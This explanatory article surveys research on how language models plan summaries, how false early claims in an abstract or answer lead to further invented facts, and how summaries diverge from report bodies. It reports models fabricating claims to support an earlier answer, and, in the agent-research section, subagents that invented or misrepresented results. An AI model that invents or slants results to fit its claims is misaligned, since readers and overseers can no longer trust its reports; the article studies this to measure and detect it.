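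Researchers tested when information about the next paragraph appears in Gemma 2 9B, using 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics. Reconstructions from just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers conclude that the model mostly represents the current paragraph and plans relatively little beyond it, though they acknowledge that their methods might miss a plan stored in a form they can't decode.

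Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in these studies had at most 72 billion parameters, and all are now old. Several studies found that signs of planning increased with model size, so current models may well plan further ahead.

### The figures of an unwritten table

The length of a response, its subject and sometimes its final answer can all leave traces before the model has written anything. Invented figures are harder to plan because, in normal use, the software draws tokens partly at random. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one possible response.

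If several runs of the spelling request produce abstracts that are identical up to the word before the figure, the activations at that point are the same in every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. The runs can still give different figures, so the activations can contain only a forecast, which is the spread of possible figures, and not the figure that a particular run will give.

Once the abstract gives 23%, the table still needs averages. A fall from 10.0 errors to 7.7 would fit, and so would a fall from 20.0 to 15.4. A cheap first test is to keep the abstract fixed and generate the body many times. If the averages vary from run to run, the model hadn't settled them. If they never vary, it may have a plan or just a very confident forecast, and telling these apart takes a test inside the model:

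1. Find two requests that lead to word-for-word the same abstract, with no averages in it, but reliably to different averages in the table, such as 10.0 and 20.0.
2. Train a probe to predict the average from activations over the abstract. It has to beat a separate program that sees only the request and the abstract.
3. Move the activations for the average from one run into the other, leaving every word in place, and let the model write the body.

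If the figure in the table changed from 10.0 to 20.0 and the text before it changed to match, for instance by describing a longer dictation, that would be good evidence of a plan. If the figure stayed at 10.0, the model was probably working from the request when it reached the table, much as most of the open models went back to the rhyme word. The researcher would have to isolate the representation of the number itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "rabbit", because the swap might otherwise carry over another fact, such as the length of the dictation, from which the model could calculate a new average.

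In the results-first case, the figures are determined by the log in the prompt, so it is more plausible that the model represents them early. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, by estimating the rough size of the sum and calculating the last digit separately. Averaging two columns of 412 numbers before writing the first sentence would take far more calculation.

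Asking the model what it had planned isn't a substitute for these tests. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had done the addition, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which wasn't the method it had used. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers. The untuned models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the tuned models' estimates were only slightly better. Yet a probe could predict length well from the models' activations.

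### Hidden reasoning as a draft

Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit when the model writes it out, as it can in hidden reasoning. Such a plan is much easier to study, because anyone with access to the text can read it. If D is the hidden reasoning, S the summary, B the body and q the request, the probability of the whole output becomes:

P(D, S, B | q) = P(D | q) × P(S | D, q) × P(B | S, D, q)

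The summary now depends on D as well as on the request, so its reliability depends on what D contains. If D includes a full results section with the averages, the model is in the draft-first case and can take the abstract's figure from there, though the draft's figures still need to be supported by a log.

Often the reasoning contains less than that. An outline might specify only that the third section will report the fall in errors by year group. This sets the order of the sections but not the figure, so without a log, the chance that 23% appears in the abstract is still about 15%. For the figures, this is still the no-results case, however long the reasoning is.

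A model's reasoning, like a log, may support only some of an abstract's claims. If the model calculates the 18% fall from the log but drafts nothing else, and the abstract also says that weaker spellers gained the most, the model has neither calculated nor drafted anything to support that claim.

The model also writes its reasoning from front to back, so the problem of order can recur there. It might begin its draft with an abstract, or settle on a conclusion and then write reasoning to support it. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. So a person checking the 18% should look in the reasoning for the two averages and the division, and then compare the averages with the log.

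## Whether later text bends to fit the early claims

Suppose a model has the log of the spelling trial, which supports a fall of 18%, but writes 23% in its abstract. It can then copy the averages from the log, 10.0 and 8.2, into the results table and contradict the abstract, or it can change one of them to match. Models from 2023 often did something similar to the latter in experiments with short answers, inventing facts to support an answer they had already given. Some newer models, particularly those that reason before they answer, are much less prone to this, though the tests so far are simpler than writing a report.

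### Two reasons for a summary and a body to agree

The body bends when the opening summary causes it to depart from what the record or a sound calculation supports. But the summary and body can also agree because they share a common cause. For example, a model could take the 18% from the log while writing the abstract, then go back to the log for the averages in the table. The abstract and table would agree even though neither influenced the other. A draft in the hidden reasoning, or a plan inside the model, could also shape both.

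An error that appears in both the abstract and the table doesn't prove that the model bent the table to fit the abstract. The model may have misread a column of the log in the same way when writing each one. Counting every shared error as bending would therefore overestimate how often bending happens.

Changing the body to fit the early claims does the most harm when the model has the evidence and could have reported it accurately. If there are no results, there is no log for the body to depart from.

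### Changing the summary by hand

To tell bending from a common cause, someone can change the summary and see whether the body follows:

1. Give the model the log, let it write a report with the correct 18% in the abstract, and keep that abstract.
2. Make a copy of the abstract in which 18% becomes 23% and nothing else changes.
3. Have the model write the body many times from each version, with the same request and the same log.
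4. Compare both sets of bodies with the log.

If the log alone determines the table, the edit will make no difference, and nearly all the bodies will give 10.0 and 8.2. If the body bends, the second set will depart from the log more often than the first. There are several ways to make the figures fit, so the comparison has to cover more than the final average:

| Results section after a planted 23% | Interpretation |
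|---|---|
| A fall from 10.0 to 8.2, or 18% | The body follows the log and contradicts the abstract |
| The same, with a note that the abstract is wrong | The model detected the conflict and corrected it |
| A fall from 10.0 to 7.7, or 23% | The final average has bent |
| A fall from 10.6 to 8.2, or 23% | The starting average has bent |
| A fall from 10.0 to 8.2, described as 23% | The calculation has bent |

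If 60 of 100 bodies differ from the log after the 23% abstract, and 4 of 100 do after the 18% abstract, the planted figure would account for about 56 of the 60.

The model can also bend the body to fit an early claim without reporting a wrong number. If the planted claim is that weaker spellers gained the most, the model could choose a cut-off for "weaker" that makes this true and leave out the cut-offs that don't. Every figure would match the log, so the person comparing the two sets would also have to check which analyses each one contains.

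The test has two complications. First, a model may treat a planted figure differently from one it wrote itself. Waiting for the model to make its own mistakes avoids this but reintroduces a common cause, since whatever led to the wrong abstract may also affect the table. Second, the model's hidden reasoning may already contain the right averages when it reads the planted abstract. Deleting that reasoning isolates the effect of the abstract, but the test then no longer reflects how people use the system.

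It also helps to plant the claim in many differently worded abstracts, because one result could depend on the wording. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, use this idea to trace false statements to the words that trigger them. They generate many prompts that keep random pieces of the original and record how often the false words come back. For a piece of the prompt s and a false output o, they measure the strength of the association as:

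Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears | s is in the prompt) / P(o appears) ]

In one example, the open model Olmo-7B had to name a successful singer born in New York. Adding that the singer "never watched the Lion King" made it more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but wasn't born in New York. The added sentence gives no reason to choose him. Sun and colleagues suggest that earlier false statements similarly strengthen the association with further false ones. If so, a planted 23% could make certain numbers and phrases more likely to appear in the body, even where the report would be consistent without them.

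### Answers given before their explanations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration of something like bending in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them first. ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time, before giving any explanation. The first word therefore corresponds to the abstract, and the explanation to the body.

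Zhang and colleagues used three sets of 500 questions, designed so that a wrong answer would need a false, easily checked claim to support it. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, for instance, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is 9,685. The researchers then asked the same model about each such claim in a new session, and GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

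| Question set | False claim in the explanation | Wrong answers: ChatGPT | Wrong answers: GPT-4 | False claims recognised: ChatGPT | False claims recognised: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route between two cities? | A flight that isn't on the list | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Is this number prime? | Factors that don't divide it | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | A senator who doesn't fit | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
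| Average | | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

The 68.6% may be a mistake, since the paper's count of 98 out of 153 is 64.1%. Either way, both models could usually reject their own false claims, so missing knowledge can't be the main reason they made them. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes it otherwise wouldn't.

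The flight questions are closest to the results-first case because the prompt contained the full list of flights, as a prompt for the spelling report might contain the log. GPT-4 still described routes that used flights missing from the list, but it usually identified the error when asked about those flights separately.

This falls short of the planted-summary test because nobody changed the first word and compared the explanations. The follow-up questions were also easier than the original ones, since checking one factor takes less work than deciding whether a number is prime. Because all the numbers in that set were prime, the correct answer to each follow-up about a factor was no, so a model that tended to say no would look more accurate than it was. A more direct test would have planted a correct "Yes" before the explanation and checked whether the false factors disappeared.

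When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the models reasoned before answering instead of after, and the average error rate fell from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. Choosing tokens more randomly made almost no difference. Reasoning first helped mostly because the models got the answer right and so had no false answer to defend.

Snowballing could still start inside the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then built its route on the one that didn't exist. Of the 58 errors GPT-4 still made when it reasoned first, 55 involved a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. For the spelling report, this suggests that a draft would make a wrong abstract much less likely, but that a false figure in the draft could affect the text after it much as one in the abstract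 could.

Later models show a similar gap on a different task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and add them. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four numbers, whereas its reasoning counterpart, R1, could handle more than 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, more than the 824 error counts in the spelling log. A model like this should put far fewer wrong totals in an abstract if it can reason first.

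### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier output. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

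They scored only the latest addition. If the history wrongly gave a total of 50 and the next number was 7, 57 counted as correct. A lower score therefore meant the model was making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history was fully correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors planted in the history rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models continuing the kind of text already in their context, so that a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

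In self-conditioning, unlike bending, a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely even when consistency doesn't require them. A wrong total, for example, doesn't require the next addition to be wrong. A wrong 23% in the abstract could likewise make the model less accurate on unrelated figures, such as the number of schools in the trial, so the planted-summary test should count errors throughout the body. The effect of a single wrong figure may be small, though, because one false sentence is a much weaker influence than a long history of wrong totals.

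Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in agents' failed runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on a simulated shopping task and 48% on a simulated household task. These are rough estimates, because whether a step was correct was often a matter of opinion.

Early answers can cause trouble in conversations too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated users who revealed what they wanted bit by bit. Models did worse when they attempted an answer early, and they relied too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts. Laban and colleagues think a premature answer contains assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. But they grouped the conversations by when the first attempt came rather than assigning the timing at random, so other differences between the conversations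 could explain part of the result.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this reading, arguing that giving a tentative answer to an incomplete request isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users were unusually passive because they never corrected wrong assumptions. Rewriting the user's input to clarify the intention recovered much of the lost performance. The objection is fair for conversations, but it matters less for a report written in a single pass, because nobody can correct the abstract before the model starts on the body.

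The spelling log would stay in the prompt while the model wrote, and experiments with images give some idea of whether the model would keep going back to it. In *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user discussed a photograph with a model over six turns. The third question assumed something false about the picture, and the next two built on it. The image was available throughout, but the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 62% on the first turn to 11% on the fifth. GPT-5's fell from 68% to 49%, while that of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 stayed at 65%.

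A log is text, so it is easier to copy from than an image, and in this study the false claim came from the user. The questions also became harder as the dialogue went on. Still, the result shows that a model may not use evidence in its context when earlier text contradicts it.

### What helps a model recover

In the last turn of the same dialogues, the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. Accuracy rose to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% for GPT-5 and 76% for Kimi K2.5. All three models could still use the image, though the false premise had mostly stopped Gemini from doing so. For the spelling report, the equivalent would be asking the model to reread the log before it writes the table.

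Models trained to reason before answering may do something like this unprompted. When Sinha and colleagues tested the reasoning versions of Qwen3, an open model family, planted errors no longer made much difference to accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the training rewards getting the task right over continuing the text. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors had little effect.

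Asking an ordinary model to show its working didn't stop its accuracy from falling as the errors increased. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn didn't reliably help either. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks used up its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and its accuracy later collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

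Removing the earlier answers worked better. Ordinary models could keep going longer when they were given only the most recent turns. The history is easy to discard in this task because a model needs only the latest total. The body of a report eventually has to take account of its abstract, but the model could write the results table without the abstract in its context.

According to the review of earlier work in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix a mistake once told where it is. Asking a model to "check the percentage in the abstract against the log" is therefore likely to produce a better correction than asking it to review the report.

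The nudging experiments that Maar and colleagues cite show that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from the influence of an early claim. The Qwen3 models may have avoided this influence because they could do each addition without consulting their earlier answers. A model writing a discussion section can't ignore the abstract in the same way, because the section has to explain the abstract's finding.

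### Agents that dropped their first claims

AI agents sometimes abandon the claims they start with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to processors for experiments. The agents could delegate parts of the task to subagents, which were separate model sessions. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

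In one project, the agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits. It had planned to headline a finding that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviour, but it dropped the claim when an early test showed no such effect. Later, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its draft's headline claim. As a last attempt, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

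The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours and decided to write about the negative result. When a second model briefly seemed to reverse that result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story, and found none. They were surprised to see agents start with more marketable claims and then give them up for negative findings. Before the experiment, 7 of the 12 coauthors they surveyed expected the agents to report selectively or keep analysing the data until something looked significant.

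In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues mention these cases only briefly, so it is unclear how hard the errors were to spot. As with the separate sessions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the check came from outside the session that had produced the false claim.

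The agents were less likely to reconsider their overall direction. The first had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five. The second settled on its negative finding 40 hours earlier than planned and never revisited it, despite having plenty of time. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

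Both original authors rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had honestly given up its positive claims but replaced them with a negative claim that was too strong.

The agents' early commitment to a negative result may have shaped their later experiments, but the same weak early tests could also explain both. Nobody tested this by giving the agents a different headline claim. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents were stuck on a belief or lacked the creativity to find a better approach. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed.

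In a rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. It still had many of the same weaknesses. With only two questions and five runs in all, two of them pilots, the study can't show how often agents behave this way. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and people fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

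Even so, it is good evidence that an agent won't necessarily keep an early claim when it can test the claim and edit its files. It is much weaker evidence about a model that writes a report in one pass, because that model can't run a test between the abstract and the results, or go back and change the abstract.

### When early text is useful guidance

The body should follow some parts of the summary. If the model promises results by year group in the abstract, it should include them in the body, and if an outline puts methods before results, the body should keep that order. Following the early text in these ways isn't bending, because the body still matches the log.

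A summary's harmful and useful effects on later text probably come from the same ability in the model. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning with the way a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In both cases the model continues a pattern in its context, and larger models are better at this. A model that was not influenced by its own summary might never write the sections the summary describes.

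The planted-summary test can measure both kinds of influence if it includes a third set of bodies, written from the log with no summary. A correct summary helps if the bodies written after the 18% abstract have fewer errors than this third set, and a wrong one does harm if the bodies written after the 23% abstract have more. A model could show both effects, in which case the value of writing the summary first would depend on how often the summary is wrong.

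An outline without findings carries less risk. "Section 3 reports the change in average errors" specifies what the model should calculate, but "Section 3 shows the 23% fall" also specifies the answer it should reach. Using the first kind of wording until the calculation is complete keeps the benefits of an outline.

Early text can also have too little influence. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study at first acknowledged rules about exploration time but later ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the length limit. The researchers attributed this partly to the way the system condensed earlier text to make room for more. On a long project, an abstract could lose its influence in the same way, and the body might then not deliver what the abstract promised.

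### From short answers to whole reports

Zhang and colleagues suspect that snowballing also happens in longer, open-ended writing, but they tested only question answering in English, with two models from 2023. None of the experiments above tested whether planting a false finding in the summary of a full report changes the body. The experiments show that an early error can influence later text, but not how often this happens in reports.

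Later text may bend less in a report than it does after a one-word answer. A model that has just said "No" has to justify that answer immediately, often without having done the working it needs. A model writing the spelling table can copy two averages from the log if someone has already calculated them, and current models can do much more of the arithmetic in hidden reasoning.

There are also reasons to expect later text to bend more. A report may repeat its main finding in the introduction, results, discussion and conclusion, so a wrong figure of 23% could appear many times. Each repetition adds another false statement to the text from which the model continues. In the image dialogues, some models were right more often when the false premise first appeared than in later turns. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B was right 57% of the time on the third turn but only 9% on the fifth.

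The risk probably varies by section. A model can copy a results table from the log, but in the discussion it has to explain the finding, and it can explain a fall of 23% as fluently as one of 18%. The explanations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are more like a discussion than a table. A planted-summary test should therefore score the two separately, since a paper could contain a correct table and a discussion that still explains the wrong result.

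## How a summary and its body disagree

If the abstract of the spelling report gives 23% but the body gives the figure from the log, a careful reader can spot the contradiction without seeing the log. Such mismatches are common even in leading medical journals. Language models also introduce them when summarising a finished text, so writing the summary last doesn't prevent them.

### Six kinds of mismatch

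| Mismatch | In the abstract | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | Errors fell 23% | Errors fell 18% |
| A claim absent from the body | The tool saved teachers an hour a week | Nothing about teachers' time |
| A stronger claim | The tool reduced errors | Pupils who used the tool more made fewer errors |
| A wider scope | The tool improves pupils' spelling | The trial took place in one school |
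| A favourable result chosen from several | Errors fell in dictation | Errors fell in dictation but not in essays or homework |
| A promised analysis that never appears | The report gives results by year group | No results by year group |

Conflicting numbers are the easiest disagreement to find, because the reader only has to compare two figures. It takes more judgement to spot a summary that makes a stronger or wider claim than the body supports. For example, a summary might say that a tool helped pupils improve, when the body reports only that the pupils who used it most improved more. Those pupils may have been keener to begin with, so the association doesn't show that the tool caused the improvement.

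An abstract that picks a favourable result from several is harder to catch, because everything in it is true and supported by the body. Checking it sentence by sentence won't reveal the problem, so a reader has to start from the body and look for important results that the abstract leaves out. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* warns that omitting contrary results, such as side effects, could seriously mislead readers.

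A mismatch also doesn't show which part is wrong. The hour a week might come from a real survey of teachers that the author forgot to describe in the body.

### Agreement and truth

Whether the summary agrees with the body is a separate matter from whether the body agrees with the record.

| | Body matches the log | Body doesn't match the log |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and body agree | Both give 18% | Both give 23% |
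| Summary and body disagree | Summary gives 23%, body gives 18% | Summary gives 18%, body gives 23% |

A reader can tell the two rows apart by comparing the summary with the body, but needs the log to tell the columns apart. In the bottom right cell, an editor who changed the summary to match the body would replace the correct figure with the wrong one.

When a model writes the body to match a wrong summary, the report moves from the bottom left cell to the top right. The summary and body now agree, but the results are wrong too. Suppose, as before, that 100 reports start with a wrong 23% in the abstract and that 60 of the bodies depart from the log, all of them to match the abstract. A consistency check would pass those 60 and flag the 40 that have correct results tables. If more bodies were written to match the wrong abstract, the check would flag fewer reports even though there were more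 errors. A report on a trial that never happened can also pass, as long as its invented figures agree.

### Mismatches in papers written by people

*Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) examined 44 articles from each of six general medical journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner checked every piece of data in each abstract against the article's text, tables and figures. An abstract was deficient if any of its data differed from the body or did not appear there. Depending on the journal, 18% to 68% of abstracts were deficient.

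Pitkin and colleagues found that 104 of the 264 abstracts (39%) across all six journals were deficient. Of these, 50 had data that differed from the body, 29 had data that the body lacked, and 25 had both faults. A second examiner rechecked 42 articles and reached the same verdict on 38. Many of the faults were minor, such as an abstract that described "42 consecutive patients" when there had been 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Others mattered more. One abstract gave 15-year survival as 48% when the body gave 58%.

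*Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions?* (1998) is a randomised trial in which authors revising their manuscripts received instructions about three common defects in abstracts. Pitkin and colleagues report that the instructions were ineffective and conclude that journal staff should verify each piece of information themselves.

A paper can also mislead in how it interprets its data, which researchers call spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) defines spin as reporting that highlights a treatment's benefit despite a statistically nonsignificant main result, or that distracts the reader from that result. Of the 616 trial reports it covers, all published in December 2006, 72 had a clearly identified main outcome with no significant difference.

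| Section | Spin in the abstract | Spin in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| Discussion | Not applicable | 43.1% |
| Conclusions | 58.3% | 50.0% |

Spin was common in both the abstracts and the main texts, appearing in the conclusions of 42 abstracts and 36 main texts. If the two groups overlapped as much as possible, only six papers would have had spin in the abstract's conclusions but not in the body's, so comparing the two could miss most of the spin in the abstracts' conclusions.

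Spin in an abstract affects even expert readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians, many of them trial authors or reviewers, read the abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant main result. Those whose abstract contained spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than the others did.

*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* covers 17 studies, with inconsistency rates from 4% to 78% and a median of 39%. That median is a poor baseline for papers because 11 of the studies compared conference abstracts with articles published later. The other six, including those by Pitkin and Boutron and their colleagues, compared abstracts with their own articles.

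| Articles examined | What counted as a fault | Abstracts with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 264 in general medicine | Data that differed from the body or were missing from it | 39% |
| 400 in psychology | Claims that differed from the body or were missing from it | 13% |
| 243 in pharmacy | Data faults, misplaced information or breaches of the journal's instructions | 61% |
| 40 on spinal trials | Data faults or omission of relevant negative results | 75% |
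| 126 on diagnostic tests | Only the best results, or stronger conclusions than the body's | 23% |
| 72 trials without a significant main result | Spin in the abstract's conclusions | 58% |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the studies defined a disagreement. The pharmacy study counted faults that wouldn't mislead anyone about a result, while the spinal study included omissions that Pitkin and colleagues didn't look for. These studies are old, but a later study of 55 articles in children's orthopaedics, *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles*, still found noticeable inconsistencies, particularly in patient demographics and the criteria for including patients.

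Language models learn from papers like these. A model that perfectly imitated the general medical journals in Pitkin and colleagues' sample would write a deficient abstract about two times in five. It would also learn to put an encouraging conclusion after a disappointing result. Later training may reduce both faults.

### Summaries written from a finished text

People usually write the abstract last, but these error rates show that it can still be inaccurate. A model can also misrepresent a text even when all of it is in the prompt.

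Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this with ten models, collecting 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding. Suppose the finished spelling report states that errors fell 18% among 412 pupils at one school:

- A generic statement drops the limits on who took part, as in "spelling tools help children".
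- A change to the present tense turns a past result into a standing fact, as in "the tool reduces errors".
- A recommendation turns a result into advice, as in "schools should use the tool".

In one model's summary of a trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide was "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that two specific weekly doses of the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

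Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at summaries of 100 medical articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad generalisations. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as almost five times as likely as the experts' to contain a broad generalisation, but their figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of the expert summaries had contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 62% of the models' summaries did, or two and a half times as many. The comparison also left out Anthropic's Claude models, which did best on the abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists,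 so a university press office might have done worse.

Asking for accuracy usually backfired. One of the prompts told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and this raised the odds of a broad generalisation by 90% overall. In the test on 100 medical abstracts, 20% of the originals contained a broad generalisation. The corresponding figures for the models' summaries were:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
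|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The instruction was also vague. A model could follow it by getting every number right and still turn a result about 412 pupils into one about children in general. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest asking for results in the past tense instead and using a low temperature, which makes the model pick tokens less randomly. The odds of a broad generalisation were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

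The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", even if the evidence would justify the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard and didn't judge whether each generalisation was warranted, so their figures are not rates of false statements. The figures do show a consistent tendency to claim more than the source, which matters if a reader sees only the summary.

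In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may overgeneralise because they learn from texts by researchers, who often do so themselves. Peters points out that many of the original texts contained no such generalisation, so the models weren't just repeating what they had been given to summarise. Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable.

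Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025. Most of the newer models they tested did worse than the older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 and the Claude models did comparatively well. No one appears to have repeated the study on models released since, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

### Abstracts expanded from notes

Some evidence on newer models comes from a study of software that detects AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. The newest model dated from August 2026. Each model condensed an abstract into a list of points and then, given only that list, expanded it into a new abstract.

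To check that the rewrites were usable, Nakajima and Mizuno measured what share of each original abstract's numbers reappeared. The average ranged from 75% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 90% for its later Muse-Glimmer. But about a third of the original abstracts had no numbers, and these counted as fully preserved. Without them, the averages are roughly 63% and 86%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the software treated a number as lost if its format changed, such as from 0.37 to 37%.

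Two people compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals. Both found that specific details were missing. One also found content that a model had added or changed, including a titration (a chemical measuring procedure) that was not in the original. The same person found that rewrites had dropped cautious wording. For example, one rewrite no longer described a reported increase as weak.

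Nakajima and Mizuno did not estimate how often models added content or removed caution. They may have encouraged additions by asking, in the second prompt, for a "fully fleshed-out text" based on a short list. The models were rewriting abstracts and never saw the full papers, so the study is better evidence about writing an abstract from notes than about summarising a finished report. An AI agent that has condensed a long project into notes may have the same problem. If the notes include the 18% fall in errors but omit that the trial covered one school, the agent can't restore that limit without going back to the draft.

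### Checking a summary against its body automatically

A short program can extract every number from an abstract and search for it in the body. It would flag the 23% in the spelling abstract if the figure appeared nowhere in the body. It would miss the error if the body mentioned that 23% of the pupils were in Year 5, and it might raise a false alarm if the abstract gave 18% and the table gave 17.9%. It could not check claims that contain no numbers.

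A language model can check those as well. Markhasin (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Analysis of Abstracts and Conclusions*, wrote a long prompt that takes a model through the check in steps:

1. Find the abstract or conclusions and split the text into sentences.
2. Break each sentence into separate pieces of information.
3. Assign each piece to one of 13 categories, which indicate where in the paper the support should be.
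4. Look for the support and flag anything that lacks it.

Markhasin tested the prompt on the conclusions section of one chemistry paper. According to one sentence there, about 90 mL of a product came from "40-fold enriched water", but neither figure appeared in the main text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged each figure in 19 of 20 runs. OpenAI's o3 flagged the 90 mL in 19 runs but never the 40-fold enrichment. In the one run where Gemini didn't flag the enrichment, it picked out the phrase but classed it as a reasonable summary.

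The result shows that such a check can work, but it gives little idea of how well it would work on other papers. Markhasin chose this paper because he knew it contained the problem, and he developed the prompt on the same paper using Gemini, which may have given Gemini an advantage. Both models are more than a year old. The test covered claims absent from the body, so it provides no evidence about finding claims that the summary states more strongly than the body, or a favourable result chosen from several.

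A fuller check of the spelling report would compare the abstract and body in both directions. The checker would look in the body for support for each claim in the abstract. They would also list the body's main results, including the unfavourable ones, and look for each in the abstract. Neither step would detect a body that the model had slanted to fit the abstract, because both use the body as the standard.

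### Reports written in one pass

None of these studies counted mismatches in long reports that a model had written in one pass with the summary first. Their rates may not apply to such reports, because the causes of mismatches are likely to differ. A human author can correct a table and forget to update the abstract. A model writing in one pass makes no such corrections, so it may produce fewer conflicting numbers. But its summary may more often describe an analysis that never appears in the body, because it writes the summary first.

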